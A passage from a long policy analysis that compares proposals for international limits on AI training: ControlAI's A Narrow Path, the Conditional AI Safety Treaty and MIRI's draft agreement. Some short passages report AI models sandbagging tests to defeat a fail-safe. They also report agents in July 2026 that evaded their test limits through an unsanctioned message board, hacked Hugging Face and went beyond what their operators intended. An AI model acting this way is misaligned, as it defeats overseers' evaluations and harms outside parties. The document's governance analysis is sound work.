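Taken literally, such a ban would cover a lot of harmless software. ControlAI therefore coined the term "found systems" for AI that developers find by mathematical optimisation instead of writing it. ChatGPT is an example, since nobody designed its weights. The ban applies only to found systems improving other found systems. People may still improve AI, and one hand-written program may optimise another.

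When ControlAI presented the plan online, one reader doubted that it should include this ban, which the reader thought would prevent few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI answered that the definition of found systems limits the ban to a very small part of AI activity. The reader replied that nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, consist of weights found by optimisation, so the ban still seemed fairly onerous.

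The reader is right that the definition covers every modern language model. ControlAI's answer makes sense only because the ban applies to only one use of these models. A lawyer who drafts a contract with ChatGPT isn't improving an AI system. Neither is a company that uses AI to design chips, which Miotti says the ban would also allow.

The ban would be extremely onerous for AI companies. Miotti's clearest example of a violation is GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5, while using it to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5 would be allowed. A researcher who uses code written by a model to improve the company's next model falls between the two. Miotti called this a matter of degree and would leave difficult cases to the courts. In 2024 he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their own models to speed up their engineers' work. AI now writes most of the leading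 companies' code, so the borderline case has become the normal way to build a model. Training on text written by another model is also common and might count as a violation.

If the danger is a rapid loop of self-improvement, the spread of the practice makes a rule more urgent. But in 2024 ControlAI could present the ban as a precise measure that would cause little disruption, whereas today it would require the whole industry to change how it works. The wording is also looser in ControlAI's 2025 submission, which rules out AI improving any other AI, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The condition that originally limited the ban is now only a point of emphasis.

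### Turning national licences into a treaty

If a country enforced all this alone, its companies would fall behind and it would probably give up. Phase 1 addresses this problem with an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The commission would check that each member had a working licensing system, enforced the safety conditions and declared its stocks of computing power. Members would also monitor one another. Developers would apply for licences from their own national regulators, which the commission would supervise.

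Alongside the limits on single training runs, the plan limits the total computing power of any one data centre. The aim is to lengthen the breakout time, the time from the start of a party's turn to forbidden training until it completes the run. Negotiators can work this out in advance by rearranging the formula for training compute:

breakout time = C ÷ (N × p × u)

Here C is the size of the forbidden run, and again N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each, and u is the share of that peak the run achieves. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty forbade runs above 10^27 FLOP and allowed each data centre 10,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, one data centre would take about eight years to complete a run of that size. Its owner would have to smuggle in many extra chips to finish sooner, and inspectors would have years to notice.

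The weakness is that a state can have more than one data centre. Ten of them working together with no loss of speed would finish in less than ten months. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked Miotti about a similar case, a million chips spread over a hundred sites. Miotti replied that training across distant sites is inefficient, because data travels between them much more slowly than between neighbouring chips, and that monitoring and sanctions would have to deal with the rest. The inefficiency is an engineering problem, and a determined government could pay for faster connections. Monitoring and sanctions require the commission to know about all the sites.

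Miotti also hopes for chips that can check whether a training run has a valid licence and how much computation it has used. Inspectors would then see far more than they can at a nuclear plant. Miotti doesn't want governments to wait for this technology, since satellites and inspectors can already find large data centres by their size and power use.

Miotti argues from precedent that states would agree. The IAEA exists, most countries have given up biological weapons, and governments quickly banned human cloning despite its possible economic and military value. Biological weapons are a mixed example, because the Soviet Union signed the convention against them and then ran a huge secret programme. Miotti admits that some states have defected, but argues that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement one nuclear power would eventually have to use force to stop another from building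 superintelligence.

### GUARD, the joint laboratory

Phase 1 also includes an incentive to join. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development, or GUARD, would carry out more advanced research than private companies were allowed to, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. Member countries would share the results once GUARD had shown them to be safe. GUARD is recognisably the successor to the 2023 consortium, but it would work alongside licensed companies and a separate inspectorate, whereas the laboratory in the earlier plan would also have set the limits for everyone else.

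Docker asked why a country such as Nigeria should expect to receive anything. If GUARD discovered a fundamentally better way of doing something, the discovery could probably be misused, and the laboratory would have a good reason to keep it to itself. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem even with AI that people can control. A more powerful AlphaFold might help someone design a new pathogen. GUARD could therefore release some results to everyone and others only to member governments. This is a reasonable security policy, but it makes any benefit to Nigeria depend on what GUARD decides is safe to share.

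Another reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and access to its models, as companies do, to make the plan more attractive to the industry. That might help politically, but the laboratory would then have investors who wanted faster releases, and the absence of such pressure is one of the main arguments for having a single laboratory.

Phase 2 would develop a science, missing from the earlier phases, that can measure intelligence and predict what a system will be able to do before anyone builds it. Miotti objects to the usual practice of writing ever harder AI tests, because these mainly compare one model with another, and would rather compare AI with people on the same real tasks and build a theory from the results. If this succeeded, regulators could limit ability directly instead of using compute as a stand-in.

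### What the red-teaming found

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, a group that organises AI safety research, invited outsiders to look for weaknesses in the plan. One entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), examined all the policies in Phase 0 and recommended changes, but concluded that even with these changes the policies could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. Its reviewer highlighted two of the problems it raised. The first is that a model might deliberately do badly in tests, or "sandbag", which would defeat the remote-worker fail-safe in particular. The second is that countries have little reason to join the system as it stands in Phase 0.

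ControlAI addresses the second problem with GUARD and its benefits, but these arrive only in Phase 1. Until then, the main incentive is fear of superintelligence, and a government that was afraid enough would hardly need any other incentive.

Another participant asked how the plan would work in China and saw problems at every level of government. *A Narrow Path* calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", which is unrealistic in a one-party state. The participant expected a series of small concessions rather than a dramatic breach: an underreported training run, then a manipulated test, until a company was close to superintelligence and its regulator was either unaware or complicit. The suggested remedy is to require regulators to be competent and open to inspection instead of independent. China's civil nuclear regulators answer to ministries under Party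 leadership, yet they work with IAEA inspectors and have a good record.

Local officials could undermine a national government that sincerely intended to comply with a treaty. They gain from growth and prestige, so they have a reason to protect a successful local AI company. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces underreported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. A treaty might tactfully address this by offering local authorities equipment and training, which would also let the international body see what those authorities were doing.

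Companies might cheat as well. In the participant's scenario, a laboratory trains several models below the threshold, partly on grey-market chips. After passing its audit, it merges them into a far more capable model. It isn't clear that merging would work that well. Simpler methods might be enough anyway, since Chinese developers had already come close to larger Western models with much less training compute. Records kept inside the chips could help inspectors reconstruct what a company had trained, but Chinese chipmakers and data centres would have to cooperate.

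The most serious problem is that a state's interests can change after it signs. While China depends on foreign chips, it has a good reason to comply. Once it can make enough advanced chips itself, export controls will be a much weaker threat, and the United States could already leave without losing much. The participant criticised ControlAI for postponing this question to Phase 1, and recommended offering states access to chips, senior roles in GUARD and a share of future profits from the start. The participant also warned against treating China as the only difficulty, because the United States and its AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle.

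Better inspection can catch a dishonest company or a corrupt official but can't keep a major power in a treaty it no longer wants.

### What ControlAI has changed since

ControlAI's later documents keep the licences and the bans, and add detail about the regulator. In the American version of the brief, the US AISI would become an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce. The president would nominate its commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Fees from the companies it regulates could fund it, as they partly fund the US Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI expects this to encourage prompt decisions, though a regulator funded by fees also has a reason to keep its licensees in business.

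The warnings have also become more urgent. In its 2025 submission, ControlAI put AGI, defined there as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, two to four years away. It called building AGI a severe danger in itself, because companies intended to hand AI research over to such systems.

The international part changed most. The submission mentions neither GUARD nor an international commission. Instead, ControlAI urged the Trump administration to negotiate a deal under which countries such as Britain, France and China would accept American standards, impose equivalent rules on their own companies and governments, and pay a fair share of the costs. ControlAI may well have chosen the version it thought the administration would consider. China would find this deal much harder to sign than the original, which at least offered every member a part in a common laboratory.

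## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The licences and bans in *A Narrow Path* would take effect at once, so a government that thinks superintelligence is decades away has little reason to accept them. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would restrict such a government much less at first. Its members would let AI development continue under inspection and promise to stop it if inspectors found it had become too dangerous.

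The Conditional AI Safety Treaty was proposed by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Its director, Otto Barten, outlined the treaty in TIME on 15 November 2024, in an essay entitled "There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and lists provisions. Neither text is a draft treaty with articles, and both lack much of what a lawyer would expect in one.

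### The essay of 2024

In the essay's version of the treaty, countries including at least the United States and China would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to "loss of control", the point at which no human could stop a system from pursuing harmful goals. The AI safety institutes (AISIs) would decide when AI was too close. Barten chose them because they know how to test models and are public bodies, independent of the AI companies. The treaty would not restrict the models of 2024 or narrow systems for tasks such as climate modelling.

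Barten accepts that a global pause would be hard to sell while AGI may still need several breakthroughs. He quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". But one more breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might bring AGI within a few months of training, which is too little time to negotiate a treaty. He therefore proposes that countries commit now to halting later. The 2025 South China Morning Post article *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* adds that neither country may be willing to regulate without the other.

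Developers could keep building general-purpose systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, or once in 50,000 years. Barten takes the figure from nuclear reactors, though Scholefield and colleagues cite a US goal for reactor core damage that is five times looser. More importantly, a damaged reactor can ruin a region, whereas Barten fears extinction. The risks also add up, so 50 models at 0.002% each would carry a combined risk of about 0.1% a year. And nuclear engineers can calculate such a figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control. A regulator would therefore have no good way to tell whether the risk a company reported as 0.002% was really 2%.

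### If-then commitments

The treaty builds on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists recommended in the journal *Science* in 2024. Such a commitment specifies what to do if a model crosses a red line. A developer might promise that if a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it will stop training until the safeguards can block such requests. People who disagree about when or whether a model will cross the line can still agree on the action, since sceptics who think it will never happen would expect to give up almost nothing by signing.

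The companies' responsible scaling policies have the same if-then structure, but the company itself draws the red line, runs the test and judges the result. Under the treaty, public institutes would do all three, and governments would carry out the agreed response if a red line were crossed. This deals with the company's conflict of interest but doesn't answer Miotti and Wasil's objection that, under such policies, AI systems are presumed safe until a test shows otherwise.

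Countries would also have to keep the promise at a very bad time. By the time an institute found a model too dangerous, the country that hosted it might have the most capable AI in the world and strong reasons to keep going. One reader of the essay asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to be able to stop there. Another objected to calling the plan a "solution" when it left the institutes to work out the crucial detail of when to stop. The Observatory conceded that others would have to fill in many details, including that one.

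### From threshold to pause

Under the procedure added in the 2025 paper, a developer comes under oversight when its training compute exceeds a threshold, whether it is a company or a state and whether the model is for civilian or military use. Scholefield and colleagues consider compute thresholds necessary but imperfect. They suggest no figure and leave the AISIs to set the threshold and decide how to count compute, both of which they describe as research priorities. The AISIs may also add other measures.

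Leaving the threshold unspecified is less serious here than it would be in a ban, because a harmless model above it would only be audited. The institutes could therefore set the threshold low and accept some unnecessary audits. They would need enough staff for the extra work, though, and governments would have to sign without knowing how many of their companies the treaty covered.

Above the threshold, there are three kinds of audit. The audit of the model itself consists of capability tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. An AISI or another public body must do some of this testing, with more than "black-box" access, which only lets testers question the model as a customer would. Full "white-box" access also lets them examine the weights and the activity inside the network, and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning is important because a half-trained model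 may have abilities that show up only after further training. The tests take place during development, at intervals that the AISIs approve.

The security audit checks whether the developer can protect its weights, source code and training data from theft, since a thief could remove a model's safety filters. The governance audit looks at how the company assesses risks and plans for emergencies, and at its "safety culture", a concept from the nuclear industry. IAEA teams assess safety culture at a nuclear plant by visiting the site, reading its procedures and interviewing staff to find out whether they understand the risks. Accredited private firms could do both audits, which are well established in other industries and need less access to secrets. The paper sets no separate penalty for a bad result in either.

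The pause depends on the AISIs' assessment of the model, and the paper states the standard for this in two ways. In one, the institutes "should be convinced" that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. In the other, governments must pause development if the institutes "determine" that it does pose one. If the tests are inconclusive, the first standard would stop development and the second would let it continue. Since Scholefield and colleagues accept that no existing test can give total confidence in a model's safety, inconclusive results would probably be usual for the most capable models.

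So the treaty could be very strict or fairly lax, depending on which sentence the negotiators kept. If developers had to convince the institutes, the institutes would in effect be licensing authorities and could demand a safety case showing that each risk stayed below a set level. If the institutes had to establish danger, they could stop a run but wouldn't have to approve it first. Either procedure differs from a fixed ban like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, which makes any run above the limit illegal regardless of test results.

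The paper gives the network of AISIs authority to pause development, but makes each government responsible for enforcing the pause. It has no rule for what happens when two institutes disagree. It reports an argument that institutes would have to recognise one another's results, because security clearances may prevent them from closely examining models developed abroad. In that case, the American institute would judge American models and its Chinese counterpart would judge Chinese ones, so the network would mostly consist of national bodies accepting each other's results. At the time of the paper, China had no single official AISI, but five institutions that together did similar work.

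The two versions of the treaty also differ in what they stop. In the essay's version, all potentially unsafe training in the member countries stops if AI comes too close to loss of control. In the paper's version, only the model that failed its test is paused, so a rival with a similar model could continue until its own next test, which might be weeks later. Neither text explains how a pause ends. Presumably the developer would change the model and apply for another test, but someone would have to decide whether the developer had removed the danger or just trained the model to pass.

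### Agreement and dispute among the proposals

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed use training compute to decide which models to regulate, with a threshold that is expected to be revised as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil would start regulating at 10^21 FLOP, the researcher Tolga Bilge at 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. The highest of these equals the European threshold and is ten thousand times the lowest. Bilge also proposes an absolute prohibition at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which the example run on 10,000 H100s would have crossed after about 72 days.

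There is a smaller dispute about relying on compute at all. Critics point out that scaling laws are patterns in past data, with no theory that guarantees they will continue. PauseAI therefore also counts parameters and expected capabilities, though it admits that capabilities are hard to predict. Others reply that the alternatives are harder to monitor, and that there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. (Some proposals from 2026 use capability measures as triggers.)

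Several plans reserve the largest permitted runs for a joint international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption. Their proposal avoids having an agency judge its own evidence, a problem that weakened the case for MAGIC, but it also removes one of the standard rewards for joining.

The dispute most relevant to the conditional treaty is over who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil put it on developers. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, and thinks most current tests are too easy to do that. A model that can't answer biology questions is probably no help in making a weapon, but one that answers them well may be no help either. He recommends first deciding what result would persuade a government to act, then designing a test that could produce it. His example is a randomised trial comparing how non-experts do on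 the steps towards a bioweapon with and without the model's help.

Righetti's approach suits a treaty of this kind, because a finding that stops a company's most valuable project has to persuade people who would rather not believe it. The drawback is that a trial with human volunteers may take months, and the company would either pause work on the model or keep improving it while the institute collected its data.

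The researchers also disagree about the form of an agreement. Some want a full treaty, while others recommend a framework convention, like the UN's on climate change, in which states first agree on broad aims and then negotiate detailed protocols. Still others think rivalry between the great powers rules out both for now, and would build on voluntary standards and existing bodies such as the G7. Scholefield and colleagues choose a treaty because the risks are severe and cross borders. They recognise that governments may not act until AI has done visible harm, so they recommend compulsory incident reporting in the meantime.

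### Verification and reasons to join

The treaty's provisions on chips are fairly light, and they don't cap how many anyone can hold. Cloud companies would check who their customers were and report how much compute each used. Buyers and sellers of AI hardware would report their transactions, and authorities would compare these reports with customs and financial records. The review also describes a proposal to give each chip a physical identifier and list it in an international registry, but the treaty makes this kind of hardware tracking conditional on further research.

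The paper ranks customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible methods of verification, followed by remote sensing of data centres, then inspections, and finally monitoring devices inside the chips. Some inspections would be routine, and others would be "challenge" inspections, which a country can request when it suspects another of cheating, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An international body might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states. These methods can reveal a large undeclared data centre, but they can't show whether an institute has been honest about a declared model, and the whole treaty depends on that honesty.

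Scholefield and colleagues favour trade and the sharing of AI's benefits as incentives. They cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify countries that meet its standards, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with the rest. If the United States and China both adopted such a rule, smaller states would find it very hard to stay out.

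The United States and China would also need reasons to join. The South China Morning Post article proposes that controls on computing power apply to China on equal terms and replace the restrictions America now imposes unilaterally. This is a real attraction for China, but America would have to give up an advantage. One reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's online summary of the paper similarly argued that dominant countries rarely surrender their lead, citing the slow progress of climate agreements.

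The Observatory's reply was friendly but gave no answer. Its summary also excludes the danger that one country might build a superintelligence that obeys it and use it against the others. An institute could approve such a system as safe from loss of control. Washington and Beijing may fear a rival's obedient superintelligence at least as much as a disobedient one, so a treaty that ignored this danger would leave both with a strong reason to race.

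### Whether the institutes would notice in time

The British AISI has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, testers can't think of every way a model might do harm, and a model might do badly on purpose.

Rapid progress makes regular testing more urgent. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament in September, reported the institute's measurements of how long a cyber task the leading models can be relied on to finish. Since late 2024, that length had been doubling about every five months. The newest models were well above that trend. If length doubles every five months, a model tested six months after its predecessor could complete tasks more than twice as long. Cyber skill isn't the same as loss of control, but if a red line is defined by any ability growing this fast, one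 model could be well short of the line and the next well past it.

Testing also takes time. Suppose the institutes set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and began testing the example run when it reached that point on day 29. If the tests took three weeks and training continued, the model would have had over 70% more training by the time the results arrived. The paper does not specify whether training must stop during the tests. If training had to stop, a developer with a few thousand idle chips would press the institute to finish quickly.

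Events in the summer of 2026 gave a rough idea of how the "if" might work in practice. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee, says that in July several OpenAI agents got around their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Narayan says that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute also reported agents going beyond what their operators intended.

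Testing still has some use, since people did notice the behaviour. But the operators hadn't anticipated it, and in OpenAI's case the agents harmed an outside company. A model audit can evidently be dangerous in itself, so an institute with white-box access to the most capable models would need containment at least as good as the developers'. The treaty's requirement for tests during development also matters, because a test just before release would miss any harm done earlier.

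No institute had to rule on whether these agents were too close to loss of control. Reasonable people could have disagreed, because the agents had clearly escaped some restrictions but were far from unstoppable. The first real case under the treaty would probably be similar, with the developer promising a quick fix and the institute asked to halt a project worth billions.

### Whether they could stop anything

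Britain's institute, AISI, has the strongest reputation, but it couldn't order a pause. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report published on 18 November, states that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The ten gaps the committee identifies in British arrangements include the lack of legal powers to obtain access and to restrict or halt deployment, and weak controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased models. The policy writer Ritchie likewise complains in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but can't compel it to.

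The government has moved a little way towards compulsory access. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that an amendment to a cyber security bill in October would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the narrower purpose of understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, and notes that further legislation and consultation would have to follow. Passing these measures would not necessarily give AISI the power to stop a training run.

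One argument against giving AISI that power is that, as the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns, becoming a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. ControlAI, by contrast, wants AISIs to become regulators. As a compromise, the conditional treaty could have the institute give a technical verdict and the government issue the order. But if the government has to follow the verdict, companies will lobby the institute as hard as they would any regulator. If the government may ignore it, meeting the treaty's condition no longer guarantees an order.

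The parliamentary committee argues that ministers accountable to Parliament, not AISI, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. This is a fair objection to the treaty as written, because "unacceptable" isn't a technical term. An institute might estimate that a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, but it has no special authority to say whether that is too high. Governments could set the acceptable level of risk in the treaty and leave only the measurement to the institutes, although nobody yet knows how to measure it.

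British powers would in any case have limited reach, because the companies that develop most of the leading models are based in the United States and China. The American institute is much weaker than the British one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration will soften the institute's findings to please the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it more money and influence.

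The Trump administration finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The underlying order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). In September, President Trump called on companies to do "tremendous self-policing".

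A treaty could fix some of these problems by requiring members to give their institutes legal access to models and a proper budget. Members could also copy the European Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market. Independence is harder to write into a treaty. Barten argues that AISIs are independent because they are public. That is true of pressure from companies, but the pressure on the American institute now comes from its own government. Under the treaty, that government would have to accept a finding against one of its leading companies, and China would be watching to see whether it did.

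Joint testing would make such findings easier to believe. The British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, which shows that two national institutes can share this work. But their countries are allies, and they were testing commercial products with the developers' agreement. The treaty would need American and Chinese institutes to jointly test models that their countries' armed forces may already be using.

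## MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop companies from building larger models much earlier than the conditional treaty, which would let them continue until an institute judged a model too dangerous. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, kept the same limits.

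Scher and colleagues don't want to wait for a warning, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control how people use it, which is much more invasive than controlling training. The agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades.

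The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector would struggle to test for that, but the definitions add a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so the inspector only has to show that a run was too large. This avoids the problem, present in the 2023 treaty and *A Narrow Path*, of deciding when a system has reached a forbidden level.

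### Free, licensed and forbidden runs

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, as in the 2023 treaty. The cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would cross the lower threshold in 42 minutes.

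The agreement works as a licensing system for training runs between the two thresholds. Before a run starts, the developer must report its training code, data and estimated total FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agreement's inspectorate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then check that the run uses only whitelisted methods, and both must approve it in writing. During training, the CTB may ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and may order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

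A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company from training a medium-sized model in Texas, and an American official could do the same in Shenzhen. The draft doesn't limit the grounds for refusal, so an inspector could block a rival's valuable project and claim to be acting out of caution. The main restraint is the threat of quick retaliation, which may be enough, since both countries would presumably want some new models. The CTB can also create exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including for runs above 10^24 FLOP, but either country can veto any exception.

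The draft also corrects the 2023 treaty's definition of FLOP, which would have left out operations on numbers shorter than 32 bits. Developers must count every operation in whatever format they use, or convert the total to 16-bit operations if that gives a higher figure.

### Models that already exist

MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, whereas the 2023 treaty would have taken every model above its ban threshold out of service. One reason is that no government could recall every copy of the existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them.

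The draft also aims to prevent large changes to models that predate the agreement. It does this by limiting post-training, which normally means the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training, but in the draft covers any further training of these models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would need the same approval as a new model, and larger runs would be forbidden. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a developer could add at most 2.5% to that in one run.

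The draft doesn't make clear whether the compute from successive runs on one model is added together. If it isn't, a developer could split a large programme of further training into runs just below 10^22 FLOP and never need permission. Negotiators could close this gap with a sentence, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it because they don't see runs that small.

### A council of two

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement. It appoints the CTB's Director-General, sets the budget and must act by consensus. Either member can also veto the CTB's decisions. Other countries may join the agreement and send the council recommendations, which it can ignore. The council's amendments bind every party as soon as both members agree to them.

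Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement by arguing that the two countries host most frontier development and that a small council can react quickly. They expect the council to admit other states with significant power or influence over AI. Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC, is a delicate case. The draft suggests following the precedent of nuclear weapons, where Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

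The Director-General can tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The consensus requirement makes it harder for a government to relax the limits, but also harder to tighten them when there is good reason to.

The consensus rule causes a more serious problem with inspections. Any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must give access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, and the draft doesn't make a member stand aside when it is the suspect, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. The council also needs consensus to find that a party has broken the agreement.

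The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own verification with their intelligence services. The CTB must pass on everything it learns to them, unfiltered. Each country would therefore probably have good information about the other's declared facilities, but it might have no way to get into a hidden one it suspected.

### The floor of 16 chips

Beyond registration, the agreement requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that is open to inspectors and continuously monitored. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would qualify.

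Each country has 120 days to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Owners need the CTB's approval to move chips, and a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. (Methods for finding chips whose owners don't declare them are a separate matter.)

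Owners may keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. A large data centre can usually stay where it is. The owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a shared facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers do. If the CTB can't verify what a facility's chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

The figure of 16 follows from the training thresholds. With the H100's peak speed rounded to 10^15 FLOP/s, and the chips achieving 40% of it:

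16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

The draft's own estimates are 7.3 days and two years, based on the assumptions that the chips run at 50% of their peak speed and that training uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Under either set of assumptions, someone with an unmonitored cluster could secretly cross the licensing threshold within weeks but would need years to complete a forbidden run.

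Ten clusters of 16 chips, however, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months if they ran at 40% of peak and worked together without loss. The agreement forbids owners to connect small clusters like this, but inspectors could enforce the rule only if they knew about the clusters. A single cluster would also need only about six months to exceed the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of an existing model. Illegally improving a published model is therefore much easier than illegally training a new one to 10^24 FLOP.

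Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals, but it would affect universities. MIRI compares the floor to a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. A higher floor would spare universities and make the inspectors' job easier, but would let people do more training unobserved. MIRI admits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but the draft allows for lowering the floor to eight.

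The draft agreement does not cap the total stock of chips, so a country could own any number in monitored facilities. The council may limit annual chip production to prevent a dangerous build-up, but it doesn't have to.

### Why the ban starts below existing models

Training DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute as a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow, and training gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, took five times as much. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit costs about a million dollars. The team didn't consider even the much larger frontier models of 2025 a threat to humanity, so it has to explain why it would forbid runs this small.

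MIRI's main reason is that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Scaling laws forecast a model's prediction error, but nobody can reliably tell from that error whether the model will have an ability such as doing AI research. They also hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

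The team also thought the models of the time might already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect after roughly one or two years, during which better methods would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable. The team cites an older estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the fourfold gap between 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-R1's training compute disappears in about 15 months. The team thought the recent trend was faster, so most or all of the gap had gone by the end of 2026, although the May summary left the 10^24 figure unchanged.

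MIRI cites precedents for setting limits below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 cut the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Both show that rivals can agree to give up weapons. But governments signing MIRI's agreement would know less about what they were giving up than the admirals of 1922, who knew what a battleship could do. The dangers of the AI models they would give up are unknown, and MIRI can't measure how much safety they would gain in exchange.

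Uncertainty is a good reason for a low limit, but negotiators can't use it to choose between 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The best evidence for 10^24 is that people had trained models with about that much compute using 2025 methods, and nothing terrible had happened. MIRI calls its choice a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts, and that secret research afterwards won't make 10^22 FLOP enough to do so.

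Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets. The monitoring could also help an authoritarian government, but the researchers argue that the current path is worse because a handful of people might come to control a superintelligence. Those people would have to build one that obeyed them, though, and the researchers believe AI developers aren't on course to solve that problem in time.

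### Restrictions on research

A limit on training compute does not stop developers from getting more out of the same compute. The agreement therefore also restricts research, more broadly than any of the earlier plans. The team says it dislikes restricting research but sees no alternative.

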